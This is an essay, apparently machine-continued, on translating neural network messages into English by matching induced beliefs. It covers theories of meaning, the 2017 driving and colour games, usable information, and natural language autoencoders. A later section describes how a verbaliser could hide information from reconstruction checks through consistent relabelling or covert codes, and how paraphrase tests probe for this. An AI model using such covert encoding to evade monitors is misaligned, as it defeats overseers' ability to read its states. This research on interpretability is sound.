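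These frequencies record how messages correlate with states. A theory that derives a signal's content from such a record is a form of informational semantics. Skyrms's list of changes in probability and β are both examples. β is more lenient than Dretske's indication because it allows a message to make a state probable without making it certain.

Frequencies show how common each combination is, but not whether it is a mistake. The ideal-listener version of the criterion therefore has the same problem with error that critics found in Skyrms's account.

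A defender might say that a message means the state that β makes most probable, so that it is false whenever the speaker is in another state. This works for a vector that is usually right but can fail for a message that is usually wrong. If only one beaver slap in ten accompanies real danger, the most probable state after a slap is safety, so slaps would mean that all is well, and nine in ten would be true. Choosing the state whose probability rises most would often give danger instead. But if floating logs cause most of the false alarms and are rarer than predators, this rule could make the slap mean "log".

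A better defence is to fix the policy at a particular time, such as the end of training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) attributes a similar idea to Dretske, for whom a mental state represents what it carried information about when its owner finished learning to use it. If a sensor fails later, messages can then be false. But mistakes the network was already making when training ended would still count as part of the meaning, and the theory would depend on history as well as correlation.

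Finally, error seems to be a problem for the criterion even if it is only meant to tell us when two messages match. Suppose that two cars use the same vector for the intersection, but one has a worse sensor. Their vectors induce different beliefs about where each car is, so the criterion gives them different meanings. It seems more natural to say that the two vectors mean the same thing and that one car is wrong more often.

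### The listener as consumer

We could use the actual receiver's belief instead of an ideal listener's. If the receiving car's network has an internal state that works like a belief about the first car's position, the vector's meaning would be the change it makes to that state. The sender can then be wrong, because that state may represent the intersection as occupied when it's empty.

This resembles Millikan's account in making meaning depend on the receiver, but Millikan's account allows the receiver to misunderstand. In an example from *Teleosemantics*, monkeys respond to one alarm call by running into trees, to another by looking up, and to a third by looking down. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because those are the circumstances in which each response would help the monkeys survive. A monkey that looks up on hearing the leopard call has misunderstood it. If the call meant whatever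 this monkey came to believe, the monkey could not have misunderstood it. Defining meaning by a real listener's belief therefore allows for errors by the sender but not for misunderstanding by the listener.

To allow for both, we need a standard that is independent of what the listener believes. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes a theory that bases this standard on the history of a sender and receiver that evolved together. The cars have trained together for a common reward, which is similar enough if we accept that learning can create functions. A defender could then define a vector's meaning as the belief that would make the receiver's trained response appropriate. This is a consumer-based account, but the history of reward mostly determines the meaning, and the belief is mainly a convenient way to state it.

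This account gives meanings only as detailed as the receiver's response. In the game with two levers, a listener trained to pull "large" on hearing "few" succeeds whenever the target is large, so on this account "few" would mean "large", whatever the number of sides. The account also gives no special standing to outsiders. An engineer who interprets a vector from a log of games isn't the consumer the vector developed for, although the belief-induction criterion was supposed to help engineers.

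Language models are first trained to predict text, which raises a further question about reference. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that a model which predicts the next word well is not misrepresenting anything by its own standard. This could be said even of a model that correctly predicts a false sentence. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They think that a state can refer to the world if training selected it for carrying information that guides successful behaviour, and that predicting text sometimes selects for states that track whatever produced the text. On their view, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

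### When a network state counts as a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns these philosophical ideas into experimental tests. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, it should carry information about the property, the system should use that information to perform a task, and an activation should be able to misrepresent the property.

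The test for information uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. The activations carry the information if the probe succeeds on inputs it hasn't seen. Harding observes that a single message is informative only relative to some way of decoding it, so the information belongs to the whole pattern of activations across the task. Likewise, β depends on the whole pattern of when the speaker sends the message and when it doesn't. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises probing for relying on this kind of correlation instead of on a state's later effects in the system.

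To test whether a model uses some information, researchers reduce that information and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If the probabilities become equal when we remove information about singular and plural, the model was probably using it. If the model switches to "was" and "were", we have disturbed something else. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions after the intervention as before it, as measured by KL divergence. This condition is demanding because nobody can train a probe for every property.

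To test for misrepresentation, a researcher corrects the information and checks whether the output improves. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could alter the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the result supports the suspicion.

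Correlation alone couldn't identify this mistake. The standard comes from the task and its measure of good performance. Harding stipulates these so that the tests can be run without first having a theory of how models' states connect to the world. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general account of representation should not be relative to a task. It also drops the condition about misrepresentation, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behaviour by itself. Someone using a translated vector to monitor a system has a practical reason to keep the condition, since they will want to know when the message is wrong.

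### Four test cases

Suppose a car's sensor drifts after training, so that the car often registers being in the intersection when it is only next to it. In the first worked example, a vector left the listener with probabilities of 0.80 for the intersection, 0.15 for next to it and 0.05 for farther away. A car next to the intersection had a 0.10 chance of sending this vector. If the drift raises that chance to 0.50, an ideal listener who knows about the fault will have probabilities of 0.50, 0.47 and 0.03. The old belief diverges from the new one by about 0.23 nats, so the criterion implies that the vector's meaning has changed, not that the car is making mistakes.

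The other car was trained before the fault and still waits, so its belief is now often false, at least until further training corrects it. Millikan would also find an error, because waiting used to help when the first car was in the intersection. So would Fodor, since the first car sends the vector from the neighbouring square only because it normally sends it from the intersection. Dretske could agree if the vector's function is to indicate the first car's position. If its function is to indicate the sensor reading, the vector is still accurate, which is the same problem as with the bacteria.

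Next, suppose the training maps have traffic lights at every intersection and nowhere else. The vector is then equally good evidence of an intersection and of a light, so the ideal listener learns about both. A listener who knew the full policy would know what the network does at a light on an ordinary stretch of road, but the criterion gives no weight to situations that never occur. The vector's history also doesn't determine which of the two it is about, for the reason Ostertag gave about oxygen.

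Suppose the network is detecting the light. Fodor's theory then favours "at a light", because intersections cause the vector only through their lights. Harding's tests should support the same translation if the researcher can change the two kinds of information separately. On Millikan's theory, the vector means "in the intersection", since that is where waiting prevents collisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Paul Pietroski to verdicts like this. He imagines creatures called kimu, which climb a hill every morning because they enjoy seeing red, and so happen to avoid the predators in the valley. Millikan's theory implies that their inner state represents the absence of predators, although they seem only to be seeing red. "At a light" is the more useful translation for predicting what the cars will do on a new map, while "in the intersection" is better for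 judging whether a message was correct.

Imagine a version of Twin Earth in which two towns have identical streets and one bridge each. Identical pairs of cars train in each town and learn to send the same vector when the bridge is closed. Listeners in the two towns form matching beliefs about "the bridge", but an externalist will say the vectors are about different bridges, since one may be open while the other is closed. If the list of possible states doesn't mention the town, β is the same in both. If it does, an ideal listener who knows where the cars are will give all the probability to the local bridge, and the beliefs will differ. Whether the definition gives the two vectors the same meaning therefore depends on how we describe the states. An externalist could add that the real listeners' beliefs never matched. The MIT course that excerpts Putnam's paper uses Twin Earth to argue that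 beliefs aren't in the head any more than meanings are.

Dretske's and Millikan's theories separate the two vectors, because each vector developed in response to a different bridge. Fodor's theory has more difficulty, since either bridge would cause the same vector and neither connection obviously depends on the other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a similar case for language models, in which a community speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English.

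Lastly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses. An ideal listener would learn as much from a state carrying such information as from one that controls the output. Fodor's condition concerns only what causes a state, so it also allows this state to have content. A real listener that ignores the state forms no new belief, and Millikan's theory gives the state no content because nothing consumes it. Dretske would say that the state carries information but does not represent anything, unless training had kept it because of what it indicates. The state would pass Harding's test for information but fail the test for use.

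The table gives the verdicts for each account. Those in the causal history row are based on the assumption that training can serve as an original act of naming.

| Account | Faulty sensor | Light or intersection? | Twin towns | Unused information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal listener | New meaning, no error | Both | Depends on how we describe the states | Full content |
| Real listener | Error, until the listener adapts | Whatever the listener infers | Same, unless beliefs depend on surroundings | No content |
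| Causal history (Putnam, Kripke) | Error | Undecided | Different | Refers anyway |
| Dretske | Error, if the function concerns position | Undecided | Different | Information only |
| Fodor | Error | Light, if the network detects lights | Unclear | Has content |
| Millikan | Error | Intersection | Different | No content |
| Harding | Error, if correcting it improves the driving | Whichever the network uses | Depends on the task | Not a representation |

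## Computing the induced belief

An ideal listener's belief β follows from Bayes' rule, but calculating it exactly is rarely practical. The score *q* averages the divergence between the beliefs that two messages induce. Andreas and colleagues call it "doubly intractable" because it has one very long sum inside another. They estimated it by sampling, which worked because they chose small games whose states they could generate at will. Nobody can do the same for a language model, so applying the criterion there means replacing parts of the calculation.

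The inner sum is the KL divergence, which has a term for every state the speaker might be in. The outer sum averages these divergences over every pair of observations the two players might make. In the driving game, a car's state consists of its map, square, direction and goal. An eight-by-eight grid allows at most 64 × 4 × 64 = 16,384 states on each map, and about 268 million pairs of states for two cars. A computer could calculate the sums for one vector and one phrase, but it would have to repeat the calculation for every other phrase and every new vector. Andreas and colleagues also used games about colours and birds, where the states are a colour's three coordinates or 256 numbers summarising a photograph, so there is no finite list of states to sum over.

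### Estimating the score from samples

To score a candidate phrase *z′* as a translation of a vector *z*, the 2017 algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw many pairs of observations $(x_a^i, x_b^i)$ from the game's prior.
2. For each pair, draw some *distractors*, which are other states that the speaker could have been in given what the listener sees. Together with $x_a^i$ they form a small set $S_i$.
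3. Calculate the belief that each message induces, as if the states in $S_i$ were the only ones:

$$\hat\beta_i(x \mid z) = \frac{p(z \mid x)}{\sum_{x' \in S_i} p(z \mid x')}$$

4. Calculate the divergence $k_i$ between the belief for *z* and the belief for *z′*.
5. Average the divergences, giving more weight to states where both messages are likely:

$$\hat q(z, z') = \sum_i w_i k_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(z \mid x_a^i)\,p(z' \mid x_a^i)}{\sum_j p(z \mid x_a^j)\,p(z' \mid x_a^j)}$$

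The algorithm repeats this for every phrase and returns the one with the lowest score. The prior doesn't appear in step 3 because the sampling already accounts for it by drawing common states more often.

Too few distractors make the divergences look smaller than they are. In the three-state game, the exact scores for the words A and B were 0.057 and 0.585 nats. With one distractor per state, the estimates average about 0.024 and 0.26. A still has the lower score, but the limit on lost reward, √(2*D*), would be 0.22 instead of 0.34. The estimate is also unreliable when the two messages rarely share a state, because a handful of samples carry nearly all the weight.

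A shortcut in the paper's appendix could do more damage. Within a single context, the divergence is

$$\sum_x \beta(x \mid z)\,\ln\frac{p(z \mid x)}{p(z' \mid x)} \;+\; \ln\frac{p(z')}{p(z)}$$

and Andreas and colleagues write that they treated the last term as constant. Normalising the beliefs as in step 3 makes the term unnecessary. But a programmer who simply dropped it would penalise rare phrases, since $p(z' \mid x)$ is low in every state for a phrase that people seldom use. In the three-state game, A would then score 1.36 and B −0.31, so B would win, as it does under the conventional method.

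### What the method has to start with

The designers of a game know its prior over states, but the other quantities are harder to obtain. A car's message depends on its memory as well as its current view, so Andreas and colleagues couldn't take $p(z \mid x)$ for the vectors directly from the policy. They trained a second, smaller network to imitate the messages from the current view alone. If a vector contains information from memory, such as a message that arrived two moves earlier, this network treats that information as random variation, and the estimated belief leaves it out.

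To model human messages, Andreas and colleagues collected transcripts from pairs of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who played 382 driving games on five road layouts for 25 cents a game. The instructions described a thick fog and another car that the player couldn't see but could talk to. A network learned from 282 of these games which phrases people tend to send from which positions, and the other 100 were for testing. For colours and birds, they used existing collections of descriptions.

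The method also required an inventory of phrases fixed in advance. It contained every driving message that players had sent more than three times, every individual word that appeared at least five times in the colour descriptions, and the 50 most frequent two-word phrases about birds. For one colour vector, the best-scoring words were "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple". For another, they were "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown". "Hot" and "pea" are presumably fragments of "hot pink" and "pea green", which the method couldn't produce because the colour inventory held only single words.

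### Colours, birds and driving

In the colour and bird games, both players see two candidates and the speaker has to tell the listener which one is the target. For the driving game, Andreas and colleagues set up a similar test, in which the listener receives a message and chooses between two possible states of the speaker. Random guessing scores 0.50 in all three.

For translations into English, the listener was a simulated human, a simple statistical model that matches the words in a message to states. This model agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours, 77% on birds and 77% on driving. For translations into vectors, the listener was the trained network. The baseline, which Andreas and colleagues call statistical machine translation, picks the message that most often accompanies the original. The last column gives the same listener's score on messages in its own language.

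| Game and direction | Random | Co-occurrence | Belief matching | No translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, vectors to English | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours, English to vectors | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds, vectors to English | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds, English to vectors | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving, vectors to English | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
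| Driving, English to vectors | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Belief matching did best in every row. For colours, the simulated human did slightly better with translated vectors than with people's own words. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the network had found a better strategy than the people in the data, and that the translation preserved it. A translator that always picks the most distinctive word might also have an advantage over people who choose their words casually.

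The driving scores are much weaker. A score of 0.57 means someone reading the translations would choose the wrong state 43% of the time. The simulated human disagreed with real people in nearly a quarter of cases, so we can't be sure that real readers would do even this well. It also learned from the same transcripts as the model of human speech, so the scores could favour translations that reproduce quirks of those transcripts.

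To test the driving itself, the researchers replayed a person's recorded moves and messages while a network drove the other car. Belief matching earned an average reward of 1.54, against 1.49 for the co-occurrence baseline. Both methods completed 67% of games, compared with 64% for random translations and 71% for two networks sharing a code. The test used only 100 games and the results include no margins of error, so the difference in reward could be chance. The recorded person also couldn't react to the network, so this tests only half of a conversation.

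Other researchers can repeat the driving experiment because Andreas, Dragan and Klein published the transcripts with their code. The bird experiment is harder to repeat because, according to a note on the code's page, the source of the annotations was unclear.

### Negation as a linear map

The 2017 dictionary treats each vector in isolation. Andreas and Klein looked for structure among the vectors, using the game in which a speaker describes a set of target objects. As in their comparison of vectors with English, they judged each message by the table of objects it picks out across other collections. This still requires sampling contexts, but not estimating $p(z \mid x)$, because the listener network interprets the vector directly.

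They then searched the training data for pairs of vectors, *f* and *f′*, whose tables matched a human description and its negation, such as "green" and "not green". They fitted a single matrix *N* to turn one into the other:

$$\hat N = \arg\min_N \sum \lVert N f - f' \rVert^2$$

Andreas and Klein tested the matrix by applying it to new vectors, passing the results to the listener and comparing its choices with the negated description. The two matched on 97% of individual objects, on every object in 81% of collections, and on every object in every collection for 45% of messages. A theory that the listener would accept only objects identical to the original targets scored 50%, 12% and 3% on the same three measures. When Andreas and Klein plotted the vectors, negation looked roughly like reflecting each one through a central point.

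Andreas and Klein tried the same approach with "and" and "or", using one matrix to combine two vectors into a third. Agreement on complete tables was 37% for "and" and 19% for "or". For "and", the listener's choices matched the prediction on 90% of objects, but the theory about identical objects reached 81%. They concluded that a linear map doesn't always approximate these operations well.

The negation result is good evidence that the code is more systematic than a list of unrelated signals. If every rule had its own arbitrary vector, a matrix fitted to some pairs would not work on others. But the researchers applied the matrix themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether the speaker network ever computes negation this way.

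No direct replication has followed. The UniReps project *Neural Babel* used a similar game but didn't test negation again. Only 61% of its translator network's outputs were well-formed rules. Of those, 71% picked out the right objects, so many of the network's errors came from failing to form a rule rather than from misinterpreting the vector.

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports a related result for large language models that translate between human languages. The researchers compared a model's activations on pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, and extracted a direction from the differences. Moving activations along this direction added or removed negation in the translation, and a direction from one language worked well in others. The 2017 operation was instead a reflection, which returns a vector to where it started when applied twice, as two negations should.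 Adding the same direction twice moves the vector further from its starting point.

### Language models have no list of states

The sampling algorithm must be able to draw states and try phrases one by one. For a language model, the most obvious state is all the text it has read so far. Nobody can write down a realistic prior over texts, although another language model can approximate one. There are also no transcripts showing what people would say in the position of a network's middle layer. Trying every phrase is impractical too, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten. Andreas and colleagues recognised the limits of a fixed inventory of phrases and suggested composing new ones as future work.

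An activation also raises a problem that noise concealed in the games. The cars' channel added random noise to every vector, so many states could produce similar messages. A language model normally computes an activation from its text by a fixed calculation, and two different texts will rarely produce exactly the same vector. An ideal listener would therefore work out the whole text. If the text is $x_0$, the divergence for an English description *z′* becomes simply

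$$-\log p(x_0 \mid z')$$

A complete quotation of the text would get the lowest score, because it is the description that makes that exact text most probable. To get "the bridge is closed" instead, someone has to decide which differences between texts to ignore. They could add noise to the activation, or define coarser states, such as whether the text mentions a closed bridge. The criterion doesn't specify which differences to ignore, and different choices will give different translations.

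The divergence is easier to compute than it looks if the listener's belief is a probability distribution over texts. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) shows how to estimate it over all finite strings. The usual method draws strings from one model and averages how much more probable they are under that model than under the other. The improved version compares the two models' full predictions at each position, not just the probabilities they give the word-piece that was drawn. Its estimates are still correct on average and vary less from sample to sample. This leaves the problems of choosing the states and searching for a sentence.

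The unsupervised translation system of Levy and colleagues doesn't use states. It learned from agents' messages and a separate set of English image captions. The translations usually captured the main objects in a picture but not the finer details. The best average score for overlap with real captions was 9.2 on a scale of 100, against less than 0.1 for random messages. Even this method depends on captions that describe the kind of thing the agents were looking at, and there is no obvious equivalent for the contents of an activation.

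### Learned listeners and language-model judges

Researchers can also avoid the calculation by training a listener, a network that predicts the state from the message, on examples of states and the messages that accompanied them. They don't need a formula for the prior or for $p(z \mid x)$, because the examples already reflect both. The simulated human in the 2017 experiments was such a listener, and so is the reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder, which predicts an activation from a description.

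The mathematical justification appears in a proof by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Suppose that after each message *z* the listener gives a distribution *f*(*z*) over states, and that its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state. In the notation used here, its average penalty is

$$H(X_a \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta(z) \,\|\, f(z))\bigr]$$

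The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal listener, and the second is the average divergence of the ideal belief from the listener's. A listener with no limits on what it can compute would minimise the penalty by making *f* equal to β. For a real listener, we observe only the sum of the two terms. If the penalty is high, the message may be vague or the listener may be bad at reading it, and we can't tell which without training a better listener. Because the penalty is an average, a listener with a low penalty might still do badly on rare messages.

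Language models can act as listeners for English without further training. Liu and colleagues compare the meanings of two descriptions using the probabilities a model assigns to their continuations. This avoids prompting the model to judge whether the descriptions mean the same. They warn that such judgements can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and that a model may label two sentences as similar without representing them in the same way. Their method takes more computation because each comparison requires sampling new continuations, which makes it inefficient for searching through many candidates. The results also depend on the model. The average correlation with human judgements was 0.66 with Falcon-7B and 0.49 with the much smaller GPT-2.

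Checking a translation against the vector requires a listener that can take in both and form a belief about the same states from each. A judge that reads only English can't do this, though it can compare a translation with another translation or with a description of the text the model was processing.

### Usable information

Real listeners can't extract everything that a message contains, and Xu and colleagues define a measure of information that allows for this. They start with a *predictive family* 𝒱, the set of prediction rules available to an observer, such as all linear rules or all networks of a certain size. Each rule turns a message into a distribution over states. The family must also allow the observer to ignore the message. The uncertainty about a state *Y* given a message *X* is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the family can achieve:

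$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[X](Y)\bigr]$$

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing the message:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The symbol ∅ means that the observer receives nothing. If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, this quantity is ordinary Shannon information. If 𝒱 contains only linear predictions with a fixed amount of normally distributed error, the quantity is the fraction of variance explained multiplied by the total variance.

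An intercepted encrypted message may contain full information about an opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But it contains almost no usable information for an ordinary reader until somebody decrypts it. Decryption therefore increases usable information, although by the *data processing inequality*, no processing of a message can increase its Shannon information about anything else.

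The inequality holds because an unlimited listener could do the processing itself, so it could form any belief from the original message that it could form from the processed one. A limited listener may be unable to do the processing. Suppose a car is in the intersection half the time and sends two bits, each equally often 0 or 1, which differ exactly when the car is there. Together, the bits determine whether the car is in the intersection, so they carry one bit of Shannon information about it. But a listener that can only use a weighted sum of the two bits learns nothing, because no choice of weights helps it predict whether they differ. If a translator compares the bits and sends a single bit for "same" or "different", this listener can always tell whether the car is there. This raises the usable information from zero to one bit, while the Shannon information is still one bit.

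Translating neuralese for people is processing of this kind. An ideal listener would gain nothing from an English version of a vector and would usually lose information. The translation helps people a great deal, but a measure based only on the ideal listener can't show why. The inequality assumes that the translator works from the vector alone. A translator that can also see the road might add true information that the vector never contained.

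Xu and colleagues tested the idea on videos of moving digits. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same Shannon mutual information. But for a particular neural network observer, usable information fell as the frames grew further apart, and the researchers could use it to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart. They also trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of predictors, but other families could often still recover it. A message that gives one observer no usable information may therefore inform another.

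We can estimate usable information from examples, with a guarantee that depends on the complexity of the family. If log probabilities stay between −*B* and *B*, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error for *N* examples is at most

$$4\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the family can fit random noise. With 2,000 examples, about the number of human messages in the driving game, and with *B* = 5 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.55 nats. The real error would probably be smaller, but the guarantee is too weak to separate translations whose scores differ by a few tenths of a nat.

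Usable information is an average over messages, but the belief-induction criterion needs the belief that each message induces. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for a single message and state that measures how much the message raises the probability the observer gives to that state. It is negative when the observer would have done better to ignore the message. Two messages can still have the same score while raising the probabilities of different states. To apply the criterion to a limited listener, we would have to compare the distributions that the best rule in 𝒱 produces after each message. 𝒱 would need to include rules for reading both vectors and English, and if several rules were equally good, the induced beliefs might not be unique.

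The measure is better suited to checking a translation than to defining one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional form, which measures what an observer can learn from one variable beyond what another already provides. If the first variable is the original vector and the second is its English translation, a high value means the translation left out something this observer could have used. A low value is harder to interpret, since the vector may contain more than this observer can extract.

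## Reading a model's internal states as messages

To translate an activation by the belief it induces, we need a speaker and a listener, and a language model has no obvious pair. Many networks consist of an encoder, which turns an input into a vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector into an output. Andreas and colleagues suggested at the end of their 2017 paper that we treat these two halves as speaker and listener in a communication game. We can then work out what the vector would lead a listener to believe about the input, and translate that belief to learn which features of the input the encoder passes on.

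They left this as a suggestion. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which appeared in 2026, use a similar game differently. The speaker observes an activation and sends a passage of English, and the listener has to rebuild the activation from that passage. Researchers working on human languages had already tried the idea that a good translation lets someone recover the original.

### Recovering the original sentence

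English speakers distinguish "I cut my finger" from "I cut my finger off". In 2019, two leading translation systems rendered both in French as "Je me suis coupé le doigt", which leaves open whether the finger is still attached. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman (2019), in *Lost in Machine Translation*, treated this as a failure to inform a listener, who can't tell from the French which English sentence it came from. They adapted the rational speech act model so that a translator would prefer sentences from which a listener could recover the source:

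$$S(u \mid w) \propto S_0(u \mid w)\,L_0(w \mid u)^{\alpha}$$

Here *w* is the source sentence and *u* is a possible translation. An ordinary translation system supplies $S_0$, and a second system, which translates in the other direction, supplies $L_0$, the probability of recovering *w* from *u*. The exponent *α* sets how much $L_0$ affects the translation's score. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman set *α* to 0.1, so a tenfold increase in $L_0$ raised the score by a factor of only about 1.26.

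On 750 news sentences translated from English to German and back, an approximation of this rule raised the overlap between the original and recovered English from 43.35 to 47.34 on a scale of 100. The overlap between the German and a human translation also rose slightly, from 37.42 to 38.29, so recovery improved without reducing ordinary translation quality.

For the test, they translated the German back into English with Google Translate rather than the system that had supplied $L_0$, because a translator with access to its judge may learn to satisfy that judge without writing meaningful German.

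Recovery is also a stricter standard than sameness of meaning. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman examined 500 pairs of English sentences that shared a single German translation. The sentences in 54 pairs differed in tense, which matters, but many other pairs, such as "She had taken a decision" and "She had made a decision", hardly differed in meaning. If a listener has to recover the exact sentence, the translator must preserve even this difference in wording. Belief matching doesn't require this as long as people use the two sentences in the same situations.

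### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied the recovery test to activations. They worked at the AI company Anthropic, mostly on its Claude models. An NLA uses two further copies of the model under study, and one round goes as follows:

1. The original model reads some text. The researchers record its activation *h* at one layer and position, and scale it to a length of 1.
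2. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. In place of one word of the prompt, the researchers insert *h*. The verbaliser writes a description *d* of up to about 500 word-pieces.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy cut off at the layer that *h* came from, reads the description without seeing *h*. A learned linear map, with a constant added, turns its last activation into a guess, *R*(*d*).
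4. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the original, averaged over activations and descriptions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{d \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\bigl[\lVert h - R(d)\rVert^2\bigr]$$

*V*(*d* | *h*) is the chance that the verbaliser writes *d* for *h*. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that when both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 0 for a perfect guess, 2 for a guess at right angles and 4 for one pointing the opposite way.

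Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares the loss with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the average activation has a length of 0.6. Always guessing it gives a loss of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. An FVE of 0.35 lowers the loss to about 0.42. If the guess and the original both have length 1, that corresponds to an angle of roughly 38 degrees between them. With an FVE of 0.7, the loss is 0.19 and the angle is about 25 degrees.

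Untrained copies can't play this game, because a model that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense when given one. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. The researchers cut passages of text at random points and recorded the activation at the end of each. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which features of the passage a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to write Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the answer. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the text, so its answers were guesses about the activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

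Reinforcement learning then improves the pair. In the version for openly available models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely, while the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the new descriptions. The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 chips.

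Nothing in the loss requires the descriptions to be readable or true. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising, so the researchers introduced the warm start. They also use a penalty based on KL divergence, a common way of keeping a model's choice of words close to that of an earlier version. Here the divergence compares predictions about the next word, not beliefs about a speaker. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also attributes the fluent English to the warm start and the penalty. Neither ensures that the descriptions are true. According to the forum post *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a warm start on implausible statements led to almost the same reconstruction accuracy, with 99.3% of the statements implausible.

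### How close this comes to matching beliefs

The reconstructor is a listener, and under one assumption its error is exactly the divergence that belief matching minimises. Let the speaker's state be the activation itself. Suppose that someone who receives the vector believes that the activation is *h*, give or take some normally distributed error with variance σ² in every direction. Suppose also that someone who reads the description believes that it is *R*(*d*), give or take the same error. The divergence between their beliefs is then

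$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert h - R(d)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The description with the smallest reconstruction error therefore also induces the closest belief. The verbaliser also composes its descriptions freely, so it doesn't depend on a fixed list of phrases as the 2017 method did.

The first difference is that the belief β is a distribution over all the states the speaker might be in, while the reconstructor returns a single vector. To minimise squared error, that vector should be the average of the activations for which the verbaliser would write the description. Suppose all activations have length 1, and a description fits two equally common ones at right angles to each other. The best guess lies halfway between them and matches neither. A description that fits only a third activation, pointing halfway between those two, would lead to a guess in the same direction. Belief matching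 would distinguish the two descriptions, because only the first leaves the listener uncertain. The length of the average could show this uncertainty, since it falls to about 0.71 for the first description. But Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* that the score compares only directions.

Denamganaï also describes NLA training as a *generative* game, where the listener rebuilds one target instead of choosing it from a set of alternatives. The 2017 sampling algorithm compared beliefs over a set of possible states. An NLA's loss rewards a description for ruling out a particular false account of the activation only if doing so brings the listener's guess closer to the activation.

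In the driving game, a listener learned where a car was, whereas the reconstructor's "belief" is about a list of numbers inside a model. That belief can be perfectly accurate even when the model was given false information about the world. The loss also weights each part of the activation by its size, whether or not later layers use it.

The largest difference is that in 2017, the probability that a speaker would use a phrase came from transcripts of people, so a phrase like "in the intersection" kept the meaning that players gave it. An NLA's reconstructor learns from the verbaliser's habits instead. If the verbaliser wrote "a lighthouse" whenever the text was about a closed bridge, the reconstructor could learn to return the activation for a closed bridge without increasing the loss. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent relabelling of this kind. Cohn-Gordon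 and Goodman avoided a similar problem by testing their translator with an outside system, but an NLA's verbaliser and reconstructor train together.

### Rewriting the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions and checking whether the reconstructor could still use them. If the verbaliser were passing on information through its choice of synonyms or the order of its points, the rewriting should destroy that information. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French all lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

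Shortening each description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, as did rewriting it to remove contradictory claims and make it coherent. The researchers reasonably attribute this to the missing information and not to a code. But it also suggests that the reconstructor doesn't use the descriptions quite as a person would, because contradictory claims together seem to help it roughly locate the activation.

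These tests are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but they would not reveal the lighthouse convention, because it would survive translation into French.

### Changing a description to change the model

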